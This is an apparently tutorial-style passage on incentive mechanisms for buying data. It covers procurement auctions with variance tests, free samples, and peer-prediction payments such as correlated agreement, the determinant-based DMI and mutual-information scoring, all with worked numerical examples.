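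Fan and colleagues prove that, for a given rule about how much to buy, no smaller payment keeps sellers honest and willing to take part. A buyer can still reduce the rents by changing the rule, as the menus for private skill did. They also assume the buyer knows how useful each seller's data is. Myerson payments stop sellers from lying about cost, but not about quality.

### What a false quality claim earns

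Suppose that sellers must also state their variance, and that the buyer believes them without checking. If the second seller claims a variance of 0.5 instead of 1, its score falls to 1.5 and it still wins. The price per sample doubles to 8 and the order halves to 25 samples. The seller still collects 200, but its costs fall from 150 to 75, so its profit rises from 50 to 125. The buyer gets half the precision it paid for, and its loss rises from 400 to 600.

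A bigger lie always earns the seller more, because the total payment stays the same while the order shrinks. Lying can also win the order for the wrong seller. If the third seller claims 0.5 while the others are honest, it wins the order and makes a profit of about 101, and the buyer's loss rises to 866.

A perfect test would fix this. Suppose the buyer learned the winner's true variance after delivery and paid nothing if it was higher than the claim. A seller who exaggerated its quality would then lose its whole payment and still bear the cost of the data. Understating quality wouldn't help either, since a seller who claims a higher variance has to deliver more samples for the same 200. Hu and colleagues prove that honesty about both cost and quality is then a dominant strategy.

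### A lenient test

In reality the buyer has only the delivered samples. If it cancels the payment whenever their variance is higher than claimed, an honest seller will fail about half the time, because the sample variance of honest data exceeds the true variance that often. An honest second seller would then expect to receive about 100 for data that cost it 150. An honest winner breaks even only if its chance of passing is at least the ratio of the lowest score to the second-lowest, which is 75% here. If the second seller stays away, the first competes with the third and needs an 80% chance of passing, so it would refuse too. A strict test drives away good sellers, especially when competition is close.

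The test should therefore allow for sampling error. The buyer subtracts a safety margin from the sample variance and cancels the payment only if the result still exceeds the claim. Suppose the data are normally distributed and the margin is set so that an honest seller fails 5% of the time. With 50 samples, the second seller then fails only if the sample variance is more than about 1.35 times its claim. An honest claim earns it 0.95 × 200 − 150 = 40 on average. A claim of 0.5 passes only about a fifth of the time and loses it 34 on average. The best claim close to the truth is about 0.96, which earns 40.6, only 0.6 more than an honest claim.

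An extreme lie can still be profitable. If the second seller claims a variance of 0.04, the buyer orders only two samples, at 100 each. Two readings are close enough to pass about 30% of the time, so the seller expects a profit of 55. Hu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that claims lie within a fixed range and that the order is large. A buyer using the auction would need to set a minimum order or refuse implausible claims.

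Under these conditions, every seller except those at the upper limits of the allowed range provably has a nearly honest report that is nearly the best available, whatever the other sellers report. In this report, the seller claims a variance of V + τ and a price of c/(1 − λ). Here τ is a small buffer against an unlucky sample, and λ limits the chance of failing despite the buffer. The higher price makes up for the deliveries that earn nothing. If λ were 5%, the second seller would state a price of 3/0.95, or about 3.16, instead of 3.

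Both distortions shrink as the order grows, because a larger sample gives a better estimate of the variance. The buyer can then detect smaller exaggerations, and an honest seller needs a smaller buffer. For normal data, the bound on both distortions falls slowly, roughly as √(log n/n), so going from 50 samples to 5,000 reduces it about sevenfold. The order itself grows only with the square root of β. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weaker for a buyer of a few dozen readings than for a buyer of large files.

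Hu and colleagues also simulated an auction for image labels. The buyer wanted to know how often a classifier agreed with people, and ten sellers offered several human labels per image. A seller can reuse labels or hire people who copy one another, so counting the labels doesn't show how many are independent. Without a test, the seller they followed did best by exaggerating the number of independent labels as much as possible. It did best by understating the number very slightly under a lenient test, and much more under a strict one. The lenient test also made more types of seller willing to take part. But the buyer calibrated the test on 200 images with known human responses, which many buyers would not have.

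### Free samples before the sale

The buyer could look at some data before choosing a seller. Data sellers offer free samples, demonstrations and free access to part of a database (*A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models*, 2022). *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) examines when sellers would choose to give samples away.

In this model, each seller's data has either a low or a high variance. Each seller commits to a number of free samples before a buyer arrives, when it doesn't yet know how good its data will be for that buyer. The buyer estimates each seller's variance from the scatter of the free samples, multiplies this estimate by the seller's virtual cost, and orders from the seller with the lowest result. Myerson payments give sellers an incentive to state their costs truthfully. The buyer may use the free samples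 only to judge quality, as under an evaluation licence.

Even a good seller may not want to show its data, because a seller who proves its quality sells less. Suppose a seller's variance is 1 with probability 60% and 100 otherwise, so the buyer expects 40.6. With the same β as before and a virtual cost of 4 per sample, a buyer who sees no free samples orders about 319 samples if the seller wins. A buyer who is sure that the variance is 1 orders only 50. If the free samples show that the data are bad, the seller may lose the order.

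Ananthakrishnan and colleagues find cases, for any number of sellers, where it is an equilibrium for every seller to give nothing away. This happens when the gap between good and bad data is large, which is when the buyer would most like to see a sample. But with enough sellers competing, the only equilibrium is for all of them to give the maximum, because one of them will probably look both good and cheap, and a seller who shows less than the maximum has little chance against it.

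In the simulations, sellers could give up to five samples. With ten sellers, full disclosure was the only equilibrium at every quality gap tested. With fewer, sellers sometimes gave two samples or none, and in some cases both were equilibria. A buyer with only three laboratories to choose from therefore can't count on free samples and may have to make them a condition of bidding.

The model also assumes that sellers cannot pick out their best samples and that all sellers measure the same mean. Even honest samples may reveal little about the qualities that matter most. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), which draws on interviews about data trading, finds that buyers of medical data mostly base the price on who the seller is, for instance on a hospital's rank. A sample doesn't show how many rare cases the full dataset contains, or whether its records are reliable throughout. A test of variance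 has the same limitation, since it reduces quality to a single number.

### What the scatter of the data cannot show

A test of scatter needs only one seller and detects different faults than peer scoring does. In the table, a seller claims a variance of 1 and delivers 50 readings. The second column gives the chance of passing the lenient test. The third gives the average squared gap between the seller's mean and the mean of a peer's 50 readings, which have variance 1.

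| What the seller delivers | Passes the test | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Honest readings with variance 1 | 95% | 0.04 |
| Honest readings with variance 2 | 4% | 0.06 |
| Variance 1, but every reading is one unit too high | 95% | 1.04 |
| Invented readings with variance 0.5, around a guess that is one unit off | Almost 100% | 1.03 |
| Variance 1, but both sellers' readings are one unit too high | 95% | 0.04 |

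The test is very good at exposing noisy data, which barely changes the gap between two averages. But it cannot detect a badly calibrated instrument, because the instrument's readings can be close together and all wrong. Neither the test nor a comparison of averages detects a fault that both sellers share.

Invented data are the most serious problem for the test. Hu and colleagues assume that the estimated variance approaches the seller's true variance as the sample grows, which is reasonable only if the seller really took the samples. A seller who makes up 50 similar numbers spends almost nothing, passes the test and collects 200. This seller might also have an advantage in the auction, since a seller with such low costs can afford to state the lowest price.

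Real fabricators often produce data with too little variation. *How to Catch a Falsifier* (Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova, 2022) examines a German survey of refugees in which one of 98 interviewers had invented all 289 of her personal interviews. It describes how fabricators rely on stereotypes and avoid extreme answers, which makes their interviews too similar. In medicine, a "very small standard deviation" helped a whistleblower expose the largest known body of fraudulent research, according to *Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* (Hujoel and Hujoel, 2026). A buyer who penalises only high variance would have rewarded these fabricators for the low variation that exposed them.

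The buyer could also reject data that vary much less than the seller claimed. This would catch carelessly fabricated data, but a seller who claims a variance of 1 can generate random numbers with that variance, and no test of spread alone can distinguish them from real readings.

Investigators usually learn more by comparing sources. Schwanhäuser and colleagues measured each interviewer against the average of all the others. Hujoel and Hujoel compared the variances of the treatment and control groups within each trial. They flagged 19 of 226 diabetes trials, and further checks raised other concerns about 18 of the 19. The review *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* describes comparing distributions and correlations between sites. Like the procedure of Winker and colleagues, these methods only identify suspicious cases to examine more closely.

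For some data, scatter does not indicate quality. In the pile of photographs where half show a bird, a careful seller's labels are half ones and half zeros, and so are labels chosen by coin toss. Both sets of labels have a variance of 0.25. To tell whether a seller looked at the photographs, the buyer has to compare the seller's labels with other labels for the same photographs or with known answers.

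### Fixed quality and quality that depends on effort

The auction with a test suits a buyer whose main problem is choosing a seller, such as someone buying existing sensor records, where the instruments determine the quality and the supplier has little reason or opportunity to invent values. The buyer doesn't need to know how the sellers' signals are related, and a seller does nearly as well as it can by reporting almost honestly, even if its rivals lie. Peer scoring, including the contract of Clinton and colleagues, usually relies on rivals being honest.

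When quality depends on effort, how well the test works depends on whether effort affects the scatter of the readings. If the second seller promised a variance of 1 but worked carelessly and delivered 2, it would fail the lenient test 96% of the time. The buyer can therefore detect carelessness fairly easily if effort only makes readings more precise. But a seller who can get away with less work can usually avoid even more by inventing the readings, and the test doesn't prevent that. A contract that compares sellers, such as the one by Cai and colleagues, is safer, provided that the other sellers do their own work and the buyer has the information the contract requires.

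A buyer with some true answers has a third option. In *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023) consider one seller who collects data and trains a classifier. The buyer tests the classifier on hidden items and pays in proportion to its accuracy on them. The paper proves that this gives the buyer at least 63% of what it could get if it knew the best achievable accuracy and could infer the seller's effort exactly. One test item is enough for the guarantee, because a seller who cares only about average income responds to expected accuracy, however noisy the score. The buyer needs to know the best achievable accuracy to set the rate, unless collecting data is cheap enough for the seller.

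The auction's buyer could also combine the two approaches by ordering a sample from the runner-up to check for bias and invented data. In the example, the runner-up is the first seller, and 50 of its samples would cost 50. Their average would have variance 4/50 = 0.08. The gap between the two sellers' averages would then have a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a shift of one unit would stand out. The extra data would also cut the error part of the loss from 200 to 160, so the total loss would rise only from 400 to 410.

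In an auction that buys from several sellers, the runner-up would also make a sale. If the buyer paid the runner-up its stated price, that seller would have a reason to state more than its cost, which would also raise the winner's price. Hu and colleagues leave such auctions to future work.

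## Scoring many similar items without a known prior

A buyer of bird labels has to compare sellers with one another, but the contract of Miller and colleagues can fail badly if the buyer is wrong about how common birds are. A buyer with many similar photographs can avoid that risk, because labels for different photographs show how often sellers agree by chance.

### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh, in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), designed a payment for two labels that uses this idea. In its simplest form it needs two sellers and three photographs:

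1. Both sellers label photograph A. The first seller also labels photograph B, and the second labels photograph C.
2. The buyer pays the first seller one unit if the two labels for photograph A match.
3. The buyer takes back one unit if the first seller's label for B matches the second seller's label for C.

Photographs B and C are unrelated, so those labels match only by chance. In the balanced pile, two honest sellers match on the same photograph 68% of the time and on different photographs 50% of the time. An honest seller therefore expects 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 units. A seller who always reports a bird matches an honest peer half the time in both comparisons and expects zero. If both sellers always report a bird, their labels always match in both comparisons, so they still get zero.

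If looking at a photograph costs two cents, the unit must be worth just over 11.1 cents. An honest seller then expects to be paid about two cents per photograph, the same as under the cheapest contract that Miller and colleagues' method allows. Some payments are negative. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest preventing this by adding one unit to every payment, which would raise the expected price to about 13.1 cents per photograph.

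The payment also adjusts to rare labels. When only 10% of the photographs show a bird, sellers who always report "no bird" match an honest peer 74% of the time on both the same photograph and different ones, so their expected payment is zero. Honest sellers match 68% of the time on the same photograph and 61.5% on different ones, so they earn about 0.065 units.

In general, honest work earns 2π(1 − π)(2a − 1)² units, where π is the share of photographs with a bird and a is the sellers' accuracy. The buyer needs a rough lower bound on this number to set the value of a unit. With rare birds, a unit must be worth 30.9 cents instead of 11.1. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest raising the payment in a series of trials to find out what effort costs.

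They prove that careful, honest work by everyone is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, even if sellers differ in accuracy. If all sellers examine the items and then flip their labels, they earn the same, but they seem unlikely to agree to do this. Labelling items without looking at them is also an equilibrium, but it pays zero.

The paper proposes removing the blind equilibrium by mixing in a few trusted sellers, whom the buyer doesn't have to identify. Any chance of meeting a trusted peer makes careful work earn more than blind work if the buyer makes the unit large enough. This can be expensive. If everyone else is guessing and the chance of a trusted peer is 1%, looking at a photograph earns 0.0018 units, so the unit must be worth more than 11 dollars to repay two cents of work.

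The photographs must also seem equally difficult before anyone examines them. If sellers can tell which ones will be harder, they can work on the easy ones and guess the rest. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) extends the approach to items that differ. Each label must count equally often towards the bonus and the deduction. Otherwise, a seller could safely give the most common answer wherever the deduction was too small.

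### Labels that are easy to confuse

With more than two labels, paying for matches and subtracting chance agreement doesn't always work. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, prove that it works if seeing one label makes a peer less likely than usual to see any other label. They found that this condition fails for the grades students give one another on a large online course platform. For example, a student who would give an essay four points out of five may well think that others are more likely than usual to give it three.

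Suppose half the photographs show no bird, 40% show a sparrow and 10% show a finch. Every seller who looks can see whether there is a bird, but names the species correctly only 60% of the time. For each pair of honest labels, the table gives the probability that two sellers produce it for the same photograph minus the probability that they produce it for two different photographs, in percentage points.

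| First seller's label | Peer: no bird | Peer: sparrow | Peer: finch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bird | 25.0 | −14.0 | −11.0 |
| Sparrow | −14.0 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Finch | −11.0 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

If the buyer pays only for matches, honest sellers earn the sum of the diagonal, about 0.38 units. But a seller who sees a finch does better to report a sparrow, which adds 5.8 points to the expected payment instead of 5.2. If all sellers report every bird as a sparrow, each earns 0.50, and the buyer receives no reports of finches.

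Shnayder and colleagues' solution, called correlated agreement, treats two labels as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. In the example, "sparrow" and "finch" then count as a match. The buyer needs to know which entries in the table are positive, but not how large they are.

No strategy has a higher expected payment than honesty. The expected payment is a weighted sum of the entries in the table, and a seller's strategy only changes the weights, which lie between zero and one. Honest sellers give full weight to every positive entry and none to the others, which produces the largest possible sum. A seller who ignores the photographs gives the same weight to every entry in a column. Each column adds up to zero, so that seller's expected payment is zero.

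Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness. Honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, no combination of strategies pays more, and sellers who don't look earn strictly less. But other strategies may pay the same as honesty. In the example, sellers who call every bird a sparrow earn 0.50, as honest sellers do. Sellers therefore have a reason to look for birds but no reason to work out which species they see, which is a serious problem for a buyer who wants to count finches. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes informed truthfulness as slightly weaker than strong truthfulness, under which only a consistent relabelling can pay as much as honesty.

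If the buyer doesn't know which entries are positive, it can estimate this from the reports. The guarantee then becomes approximate, so a seller might gain a small amount ε by lying. According to a comparison in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019), the number of items required grows as 1/ε², so halving the possible gain takes four times as many items.

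### Paying by the determinant

Kong's own mechanism doesn't require the buyer to estimate any correlations. It uses the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For two labels, this is the probability that both sellers report a bird times the probability that both report none, minus the product of the probabilities of the two ways to disagree. For careful sellers and the balanced pile, the determinant is

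0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09.

If the two sellers' reports are independent, the determinant is zero. Kong calls its absolute value the determinant-based mutual information, or DMI. To pay a seller, the buyer estimates the square of the determinant:

1. The buyer gives two sellers the same items, at least 2C of them, where C is the number of possible labels. This means at least four photographs for two labels and six for three.
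2. The buyer splits the items into two groups of at least C.
3. For each group, the buyer makes a C × C table that counts how often each pair of labels occurs.
4. The payment is the determinant of the first table times the determinant of the second.

On average, each determinant is proportional to the true one. Because the groups are independent, the product of the two determinants is on average proportional to the square of the true one. If the buyer used a single table and squared its determinant, blind sellers would profit from random fluctuations, because a square is never negative. Multiplying two separate determinants avoids this. The buyer also doesn't need to know whether the sellers tend to agree or disagree, because if they systematically disagree, both determinants are usually negative and their product is positive.

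We can show that honesty pays best by writing a seller's strategy as a table S that gives the probability of each report for each signal. The joint table of reports is then S times the table that honest reports would have produced. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so misreporting multiplies the true determinant by det S. det S lies between −1 and 1, and reaches either limit only if the seller reports honestly or consistently swaps labels. A seller who flips one label in ten has det S = 0.8 and gets 0.8² = 64% of the honest payment. A seller who looks at a random half of the photographs and guesses the rest has det S = 0.5 and gets 25%.

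If the peer also misreports, the determinant is multiplied by another factor, which the first seller can't influence. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy among strategies that apply the same rule to every item. But if the peer guesses, that factor is zero, so the first seller's expected payment is zero regardless of what they report. Kong's theorem assumes that sellers already have their signals, so it doesn't account for the effort of examining the items.

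The next table compares the three payments for sparrows and finches. The figures for correlated agreement and simple matching are in units per photograph, and those for DMI are squared determinants.

| Payment | All are honest | All call every bird a sparrow | All label blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches minus chance | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Squared determinant | 0.00000064 | 0 | 0 |

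Only the determinant rewards sellers for distinguishing the two species. But because sellers distinguish them so poorly, the squared determinant is less than 1/2,000 of its maximum for three labels. The buyer would have to multiply it by a very large factor, which would make the payment vary widely by chance.

### Sellers who see the whole batch

Real sellers may not apply the same rule to every item. For example, a teacher who has failed nine essays may hesitate to fail the tenth. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) shows that a seller who sees the whole batch before reporting cannot gain by choosing all the labels together, as long as the peers apply the same rule to every item. It is therefore still an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly.

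But the two stronger guarantees fail. Suppose two sellers get four photographs in the same order and both report bird, no bird, bird, no bird without looking at them. Each pair of photographs then gives a determinant of 1, so the payment is always 1. Two honest sellers who never make mistakes would earn 1/4 on average, and two who are right 80% of the time would earn about 0.03. Honesty isn't a best response to a peer who uses this pattern, and the uninformative equilibrium in which both sellers use it pays much more than the honest one.

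Kong's mechanism defeats this trick by giving each seller the items in a separate random order. Each seller's pattern then falls on different photographs, and the expected payment drops to zero. The buyer must still prevent sellers from coordinating on something visible in the photographs, such as whether the sky is blue.

Frongillo also notes that the determinant payment is generally not truthful when signals vary by degree and sellers have to fit them into a few labels.

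### How many items are enough

In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) study payments whose expected value is a mutual information, which they define as a measure that is zero for independent reports and never rises when a seller distorts a report. They prove that with a fixed number of three or fewer shared items, the expected value of any such payment must always be zero. With four or five items and two labels, the squared determinant is the only other possibility, apart from its scale, but with six items there are more.

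Dasgupta and Ghosh need fewer items because they assume that careful sellers are right more often than not. Their payment is negative on average for sellers who systematically disagree, so it doesn't count as a mutual information. Aznag and colleagues report that Kong has since extended the result to any number n of labels. Payments of this kind need at least 2n items, and none exists for a fixed number of items when the two sellers choose from different numbers of labels.

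Four photographs are enough to make the average payment right, but individual payments vary widely. Looking at four photographs costs a seller eight cents, and the buyer has to set Kong's unit at $2.47 for the expected payment in the balanced pile to match that cost. An honest seller then gets nothing 92% of the time, receives $2.47 about 6% of the time, and owes $2.47 about 2% of the time.

Part of this variation comes from the way the buyer happens to split the photographs. Aznag and colleagues remove it by averaging over all possible orders, and prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same number of items varies less. With four photographs, their payment depends only on how often each pair of labels occurs:

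- If both sellers report a bird twice and no bird twice, and always agree, the payment is 1.65 dollars. It is the same if they always disagree, with each of the two kinds of disagreement occurring twice.
- If each of the four possible pairs occurs once, the seller owes 82 cents.
- In all other cases, the payment is zero.

This reduces the standard deviation from about 69 cents to 52 cents, still more than six times the expected payment. More photographs help, but slowly. With 100 photographs, the standard deviation is about half the expected payment, and reducing it to a tenth of the payment takes about 2,700.

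Many buyers also want to know which seller is better. Kong proves that with at least three informative sellers, the differences between their expected payments are proportional to the differences in their quality, measured by how well their reports would match the truth. Suppose two sellers are right 80% of the time and a third 70%. Kong's general bound would require more than a billion photographs to keep the risk of ranking the third seller above a given one of the other two at 5%. But the bound has to cover unfavourable cases. For this example, a normal approximation suggests that about 300 photographs would be enough, which is realistic for someone who buys labels in bulk.

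Other payments are possible if the number of items can vary. In one from Aznag and colleagues, the buyer asks the seller to label photographs until the seller repeats the first label. The buyer pays one unit if the peer's labels for the first and last photographs match, and deducts one if the peer's labels for the first two match. With three labels, this takes at most four photographs on average. The payment rewards any distinction that helps predict the peer's labels, even when the determinant is zero. A faster version increases the payment with the number of questions, so a seller can earn more by avoiding the first label to prolong the questioning.

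### What a buyer can elicit

In *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) study when a payment can make honesty strictly best for every distribution the buyer considers possible. They focus on payments that score each item separately and add the scores. This class includes correlated agreement but not the determinant-based payment.

Two piles of photographs illustrate why extra items help. Birds appear in 10% of the photographs in the first pile and 90% in the second. In the first pile, a seller who sees a bird thinks there is a 38% chance that the peer reports one, while a seller who sees none thinks the chance is 22%. In the second, the figures are 78% and 62%. A payment for a single item in effect sets a threshold for this belief, above which the seller earns more by reporting a bird. To reward truthful reports, the threshold must lie between 22% and 38% for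 the first pile and between 62% and 78% for the second, so no single threshold works for both. Subtracting chance agreement moves the threshold to the overall share of birds in the peer's reports, which is 26% for the first pile and 74% for the second.

Zheng and colleagues generalise this to any number of labels. The boundaries between beliefs must form a power diagram, which assigns each possible belief to the nearest of several centres after adjusting the distance to each centre by that centre's weight. The diagram's parameters must also change linearly with the overall frequencies of the peers' reports. An item-by-item payment can make honesty strictly best if and only if the buyer's problem meets both conditions.

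A weaker condition applies to every payment, including the determinant. If the names of one seller's labels were erased from the joint frequencies of all reports, the buyer must know enough to restore them. In the balanced pile, a buyer who knows only the frequencies cannot tell a careful seller from one who reverses every label. The buyer could tell the two apart by knowing that sellers are usually right, or by having a few photographs with known answers.

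With three or more labels, even more strategies tie with honest reporting under the determinant. Frongillo shows that a seller can report honestly in one group of items and rotate three labels in the other (first to second, second to third, third to first) without losing money. The seller cannot plan this if the buyer splits the items at random after receiving the reports.

Buyers may also want less than a full report, such as only the probability that a photograph shows a sparrow. Zheng and colleagues prove that when two sellers' signals are independent given the truth and the buyer is uncertain about the distribution, item-by-item payments can't elicit a linear summary like this unless it reveals the seller's whole posterior. The buyer would have to ask for the probability of every possibility.

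### Rewarding agreement on rankings

Plain agreement works better when the buyer wants a ranking. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) consider sellers who rank items such as conference papers, student essays or a language model's answers. For every pair of items, a seller gains a point if a peer puts them in the same order and loses a point otherwise. Ten photographs ranked by sharpness form 45 pairs, so a seller's score against one peer ranges from −45 to 45.

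A bonus for matching labels fails when sellers know which label is popular. Asking sellers which of two photographs is sharper avoids this problem if they have no reason beforehand to favor either one. A seller who finds the first photograph sharper should then expect a peer to find the same, however surprising the seller's other observations are. If two sellers each order a given pair correctly 80% of the time, they agree 68% of the time. With one point for agreeing and minus one for disagreeing, each earns 0.36 points on average. Guessing earns zero on average, so the buyer doesn't need to subtract anything for chance agreement.

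The paper assumes that the items are interchangeable before anyone sees them, that sellers treat them without favouritism, and that every seller is more likely to see two items in their true order than reversed. Several standard models of rankings meet these conditions. Sellers may differ in accuracy and may know much more than they report. For example, the buyer can ask a reviewer with detailed notes on each submission for only a ranking without weakening the guarantee.

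If the peers are honest, an honest ranking also gives a seller at least as good a chance of reaching any given payment as any other ranking. This is a stronger guarantee than a higher average payment, and it matters to sellers who dislike risk or need a minimum score to be hired again. The proof starts with a dishonest ranking and corrects it by swapping neighbouring items, one pair at a time. Each swap changes the score for only that pair, and the peers are more likely to agree with the corrected order.

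All sellers could still submit the same ranking without looking at the items, such as the order in which the files arrive. The buyer can prevent this by renaming and shuffling the items separately for each seller. Honest reporting then pays more than any other combination of strategies, except one where every seller completely reverses their ranking.

Sellers can also report only their top few items, sort items into tiers or rank a subset. If they rank different subsets, the buyer should score each seller against one randomly chosen peer, because adding up scores from several peers of unequal accuracy can make the worst payment more likely for an honest seller than for a dishonest one. In experiments with simulated rankings and a dataset of sushi preferences, this mechanism's payments responded more strongly to the quality of reports than the other tested mechanisms' payments did.

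The requirement that items look alike beforehand is probably the hardest to meet in practice. If sellers can see file sizes and expect larger files to be sharper, a seller who finds a small file sharper than a large one may still expect the peer to rank the small file lower. The buyer should remove such hints where possible.

### Sellers with different habits

Correlated agreement assumes that one table describes every pair of sellers. When sellers make different kinds of errors, scoring them with the wrong table can penalize honest reports. Suppose a buyer wants photographs graded as poor, fair or good, and the photographs are equally likely to be of low, middle or high quality. Four-fifths of the sellers are lenient and grade the three levels as fair, good and good, respectively. The others are strict and grade them as poor, poor and fair.

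A strict seller rates as "fair" the same photographs that a lenient seller rates as "good", but a table that pools all sellers obscures this because most sellers are lenient. The next table shows what a strict seller earns per photograph when the other sellers are honest.

| Buyer's method | Strict seller is honest | Strict seller raises every grade by one |
|---|---|---|
| One table for all sellers | 0 | 0.18 |
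| Separate tables for the two groups | 0.27 | −0.13 |

In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (2020), Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues propose grouping sellers by their error patterns and using a separate table for each combination of groups. The buyer can learn the groups from the reports, using methods related to Dawid and Skene's 1979 work on estimating observers' error rates. The result is approximate informed truthfulness, meaning that a seller can gain only a small amount, ε, by misreporting, whether alone or together with others. Agarwal and colleagues find this approximation reasonable on real data even with few groups.

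Grouping greatly reduces the amount of data the buyer needs, as *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) also notes. 100 sellers form 4,950 pairs, and few pairs will have labelled enough of the same photographs to fill their own table. Two groups need only three tables, and five groups need 15.

Learning about a small group can still take a lot of data. If the buyer in the example pairs sellers at random, both will be strict only 4% of the time, so collecting 1,000 shared photographs for the strict sellers' table would take about 25,000 in total. The buyer could reduce this by deliberately pairing strict sellers once it had identified them. Using more groups describes each seller better but leaves less data for each table, so the buyer has to balance errors from grouping unlike sellers against errors from small samples.

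## Paying for whole datasets by mutual information

Payments for labels compare sellers item by item. This doesn't suit whole files, such as two hospitals' patient records, because no record in one file has a counterpart in the other. But both files depend on the same unknown facts, such as how strongly blood pressure predicts heart disease. Chen, Shen and Zheng designed a contract that pays for the information the files share about these facts. The buyer needs a statistical model that connects each file to the facts it wants to learn, but no test data.

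### Why altered data lose information

Two datasets have high mutual information when one makes the other much easier to predict. A seller cannot increase the mutual information between its dataset and the others by altering its data, a result known as the data-processing inequality. The seller knows about the other datasets only through its own data, so deleting, copying or changing records can lose information about them but cannot add any.

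The mutual information between two honest sellers' labels for the same photograph is 0.066, using natural logarithms, if each seller is right 80% of the time. It falls to 0.042 if one of them flips one label in ten at random, and to zero if that seller always reports a bird.

Reversing every label removes no information from a dataset, because anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it. To discourage this lie as well, the buyer has to interpret each report literally and use a model of what honest reports look like.

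### From a sum to a score

Let θ stand for whatever the buyer wants to learn, such as whether a photograph shows a bird. The buyer starts with a prior, p(θ). Its model gives one posterior based only on the first seller's data, p(θ|D₁), and another based only on the second seller's, p(θ|D₂). The contract uses the sum

Σ p(θ|D₁) p(θ|D₂) / p(θ), taken over all possible values of θ.

The sum is large when both datasets support the same value of θ, especially if that value seemed unlikely beforehand. In the balanced pile, the sum is 0.8 × 0.8/0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2/0.5 = 1.36 when two sellers agree on a photograph and 2 × 0.8 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.64 when they disagree. When only 10% of the photographs show a bird, the sum is 1.48 if the sellers agree that there is a bird, but only 1.06 if they agree that there is none.

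If the datasets are independent given θ, the sum equals p(D₁, D₂)/[p(D₁)p(D₂)]. This is the probability of getting both datasets, divided by what that probability would be if they were unrelated. We can prove this by writing p(D₁, D₂) as the sum over θ of p(θ)p(D₁|θ)p(D₂|θ). By Bayes' rule, p(D₁|θ) = p(θ|D₁)p(D₁)/p(θ), and likewise for D₂. Substituting these and dividing by p(D₁)p(D₂) gives the sum above.

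With this form, the buyer doesn't need to make a forecast for every possible file. If θ has two possible values, the buyer only has to add two terms, however long the files are. The buyer can also leave parts of the data out of its model. For example, to learn how blood pressure affects heart disease, it needs a model of disease at a given blood pressure, but not of how blood pressure varies among patients.

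The score is the natural logarithm of the sum, which equals ln p(D₂|D₁) − ln p(D₂). The first term is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to a forecast of the second seller's data given the first seller's. The first seller's report doesn't affect the second term, so honesty is a best response to an honest peer, as in the contract of Miller and colleagues. If both sellers are honest, the average score is the mutual information, 0.68 ln 1.36 + 0.32 ln 0.64 ≈ 0.066. If one seller reverses every label and the other is honest, the average is −0.205.

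*Water from Two Rocks* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) develops this approach for forecasts. In its main example, one forecaster knows a startup's products and target customers, and another has a survey of amateur investors. The buyer wants to pay for good forecasts before anyone knows whether the company will succeed. If the buyer paid for agreement, both forecasters could get paid by predicting certain success for every company. Kong and Schoenebeck reward mutual information instead, and use the same measure to train a pair of prediction programs without known outcomes.

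The general principle of paying sellers the mutual information between their reports and their peers' reports comes from a framework that the same two researchers published in a 2019 journal article. The framework allows many measures of mutual information. One corresponds to the payment that subtracts chance agreement, and another is Kong's determinant. Chen, Shen and Zheng apply the principle to data, so the buyer computes the forecasts from the sellers' files.

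### Keeping payments between zero and a fixed share

The score can be negative, and it is minus infinity if the sum is zero. A buyer with a budget of B and n sellers therefore rescales it:

1. All sellers submit their files.
2. For each seller, the buyer pools the other sellers' files and calculates the score s of the seller's own file against them.
3. The buyer finds a lower limit L and an upper limit R for the score, which must not depend on what the sellers reported.
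4. The buyer pays the seller (B/n) × (s − L)/(R − L). If the sum is zero, meaning that the model rules out this combination of files, the seller gets nothing.

No payment is negative, and the total never exceeds B. Since every seller faces the same L and R, rescaling doesn't change which report is best.

For one photograph and two sellers, the limits are ln 0.64 and ln 1.36. If each seller's share is 100, a seller gets 100 for agreeing with the other and nothing for disagreeing. An honest seller expects 68, one who reverses the label expects 32, and one who invents a label expects 50.

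The 50 results from the rule against negative payments. Before rescaling, an invented label scores −0.069 on average, so a seller with no data would do better to stay away. Rescaling adds enough to every score, including that seller's, to make the worst outcome zero. Any contract that never charges a seller has this problem if invented data sometimes earn money. Chen, Shen and Zheng concede that someone with no real data can make a profit this way, and a larger one by opening several accounts. They see a trade-off between attracting honest sellers and keeping out dishonest ones.

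The limits also affect how much a seller gains by being honest. The exact limits are easy to find for one photograph but hard to find for large files, so Chen, Shen and Zheng give a general formula that is quick to calculate but sets the limits much wider than necessary. The next table shows how much this reduces the incentive.

| Seller | Average score | Payment with exact limits | Payment with general limits |
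|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.066 | 68 | 87.7 |
| Invents a label | −0.069 | 50 | 85.0 |
| Reverses the label | −0.205 | 32 | 82.3 |

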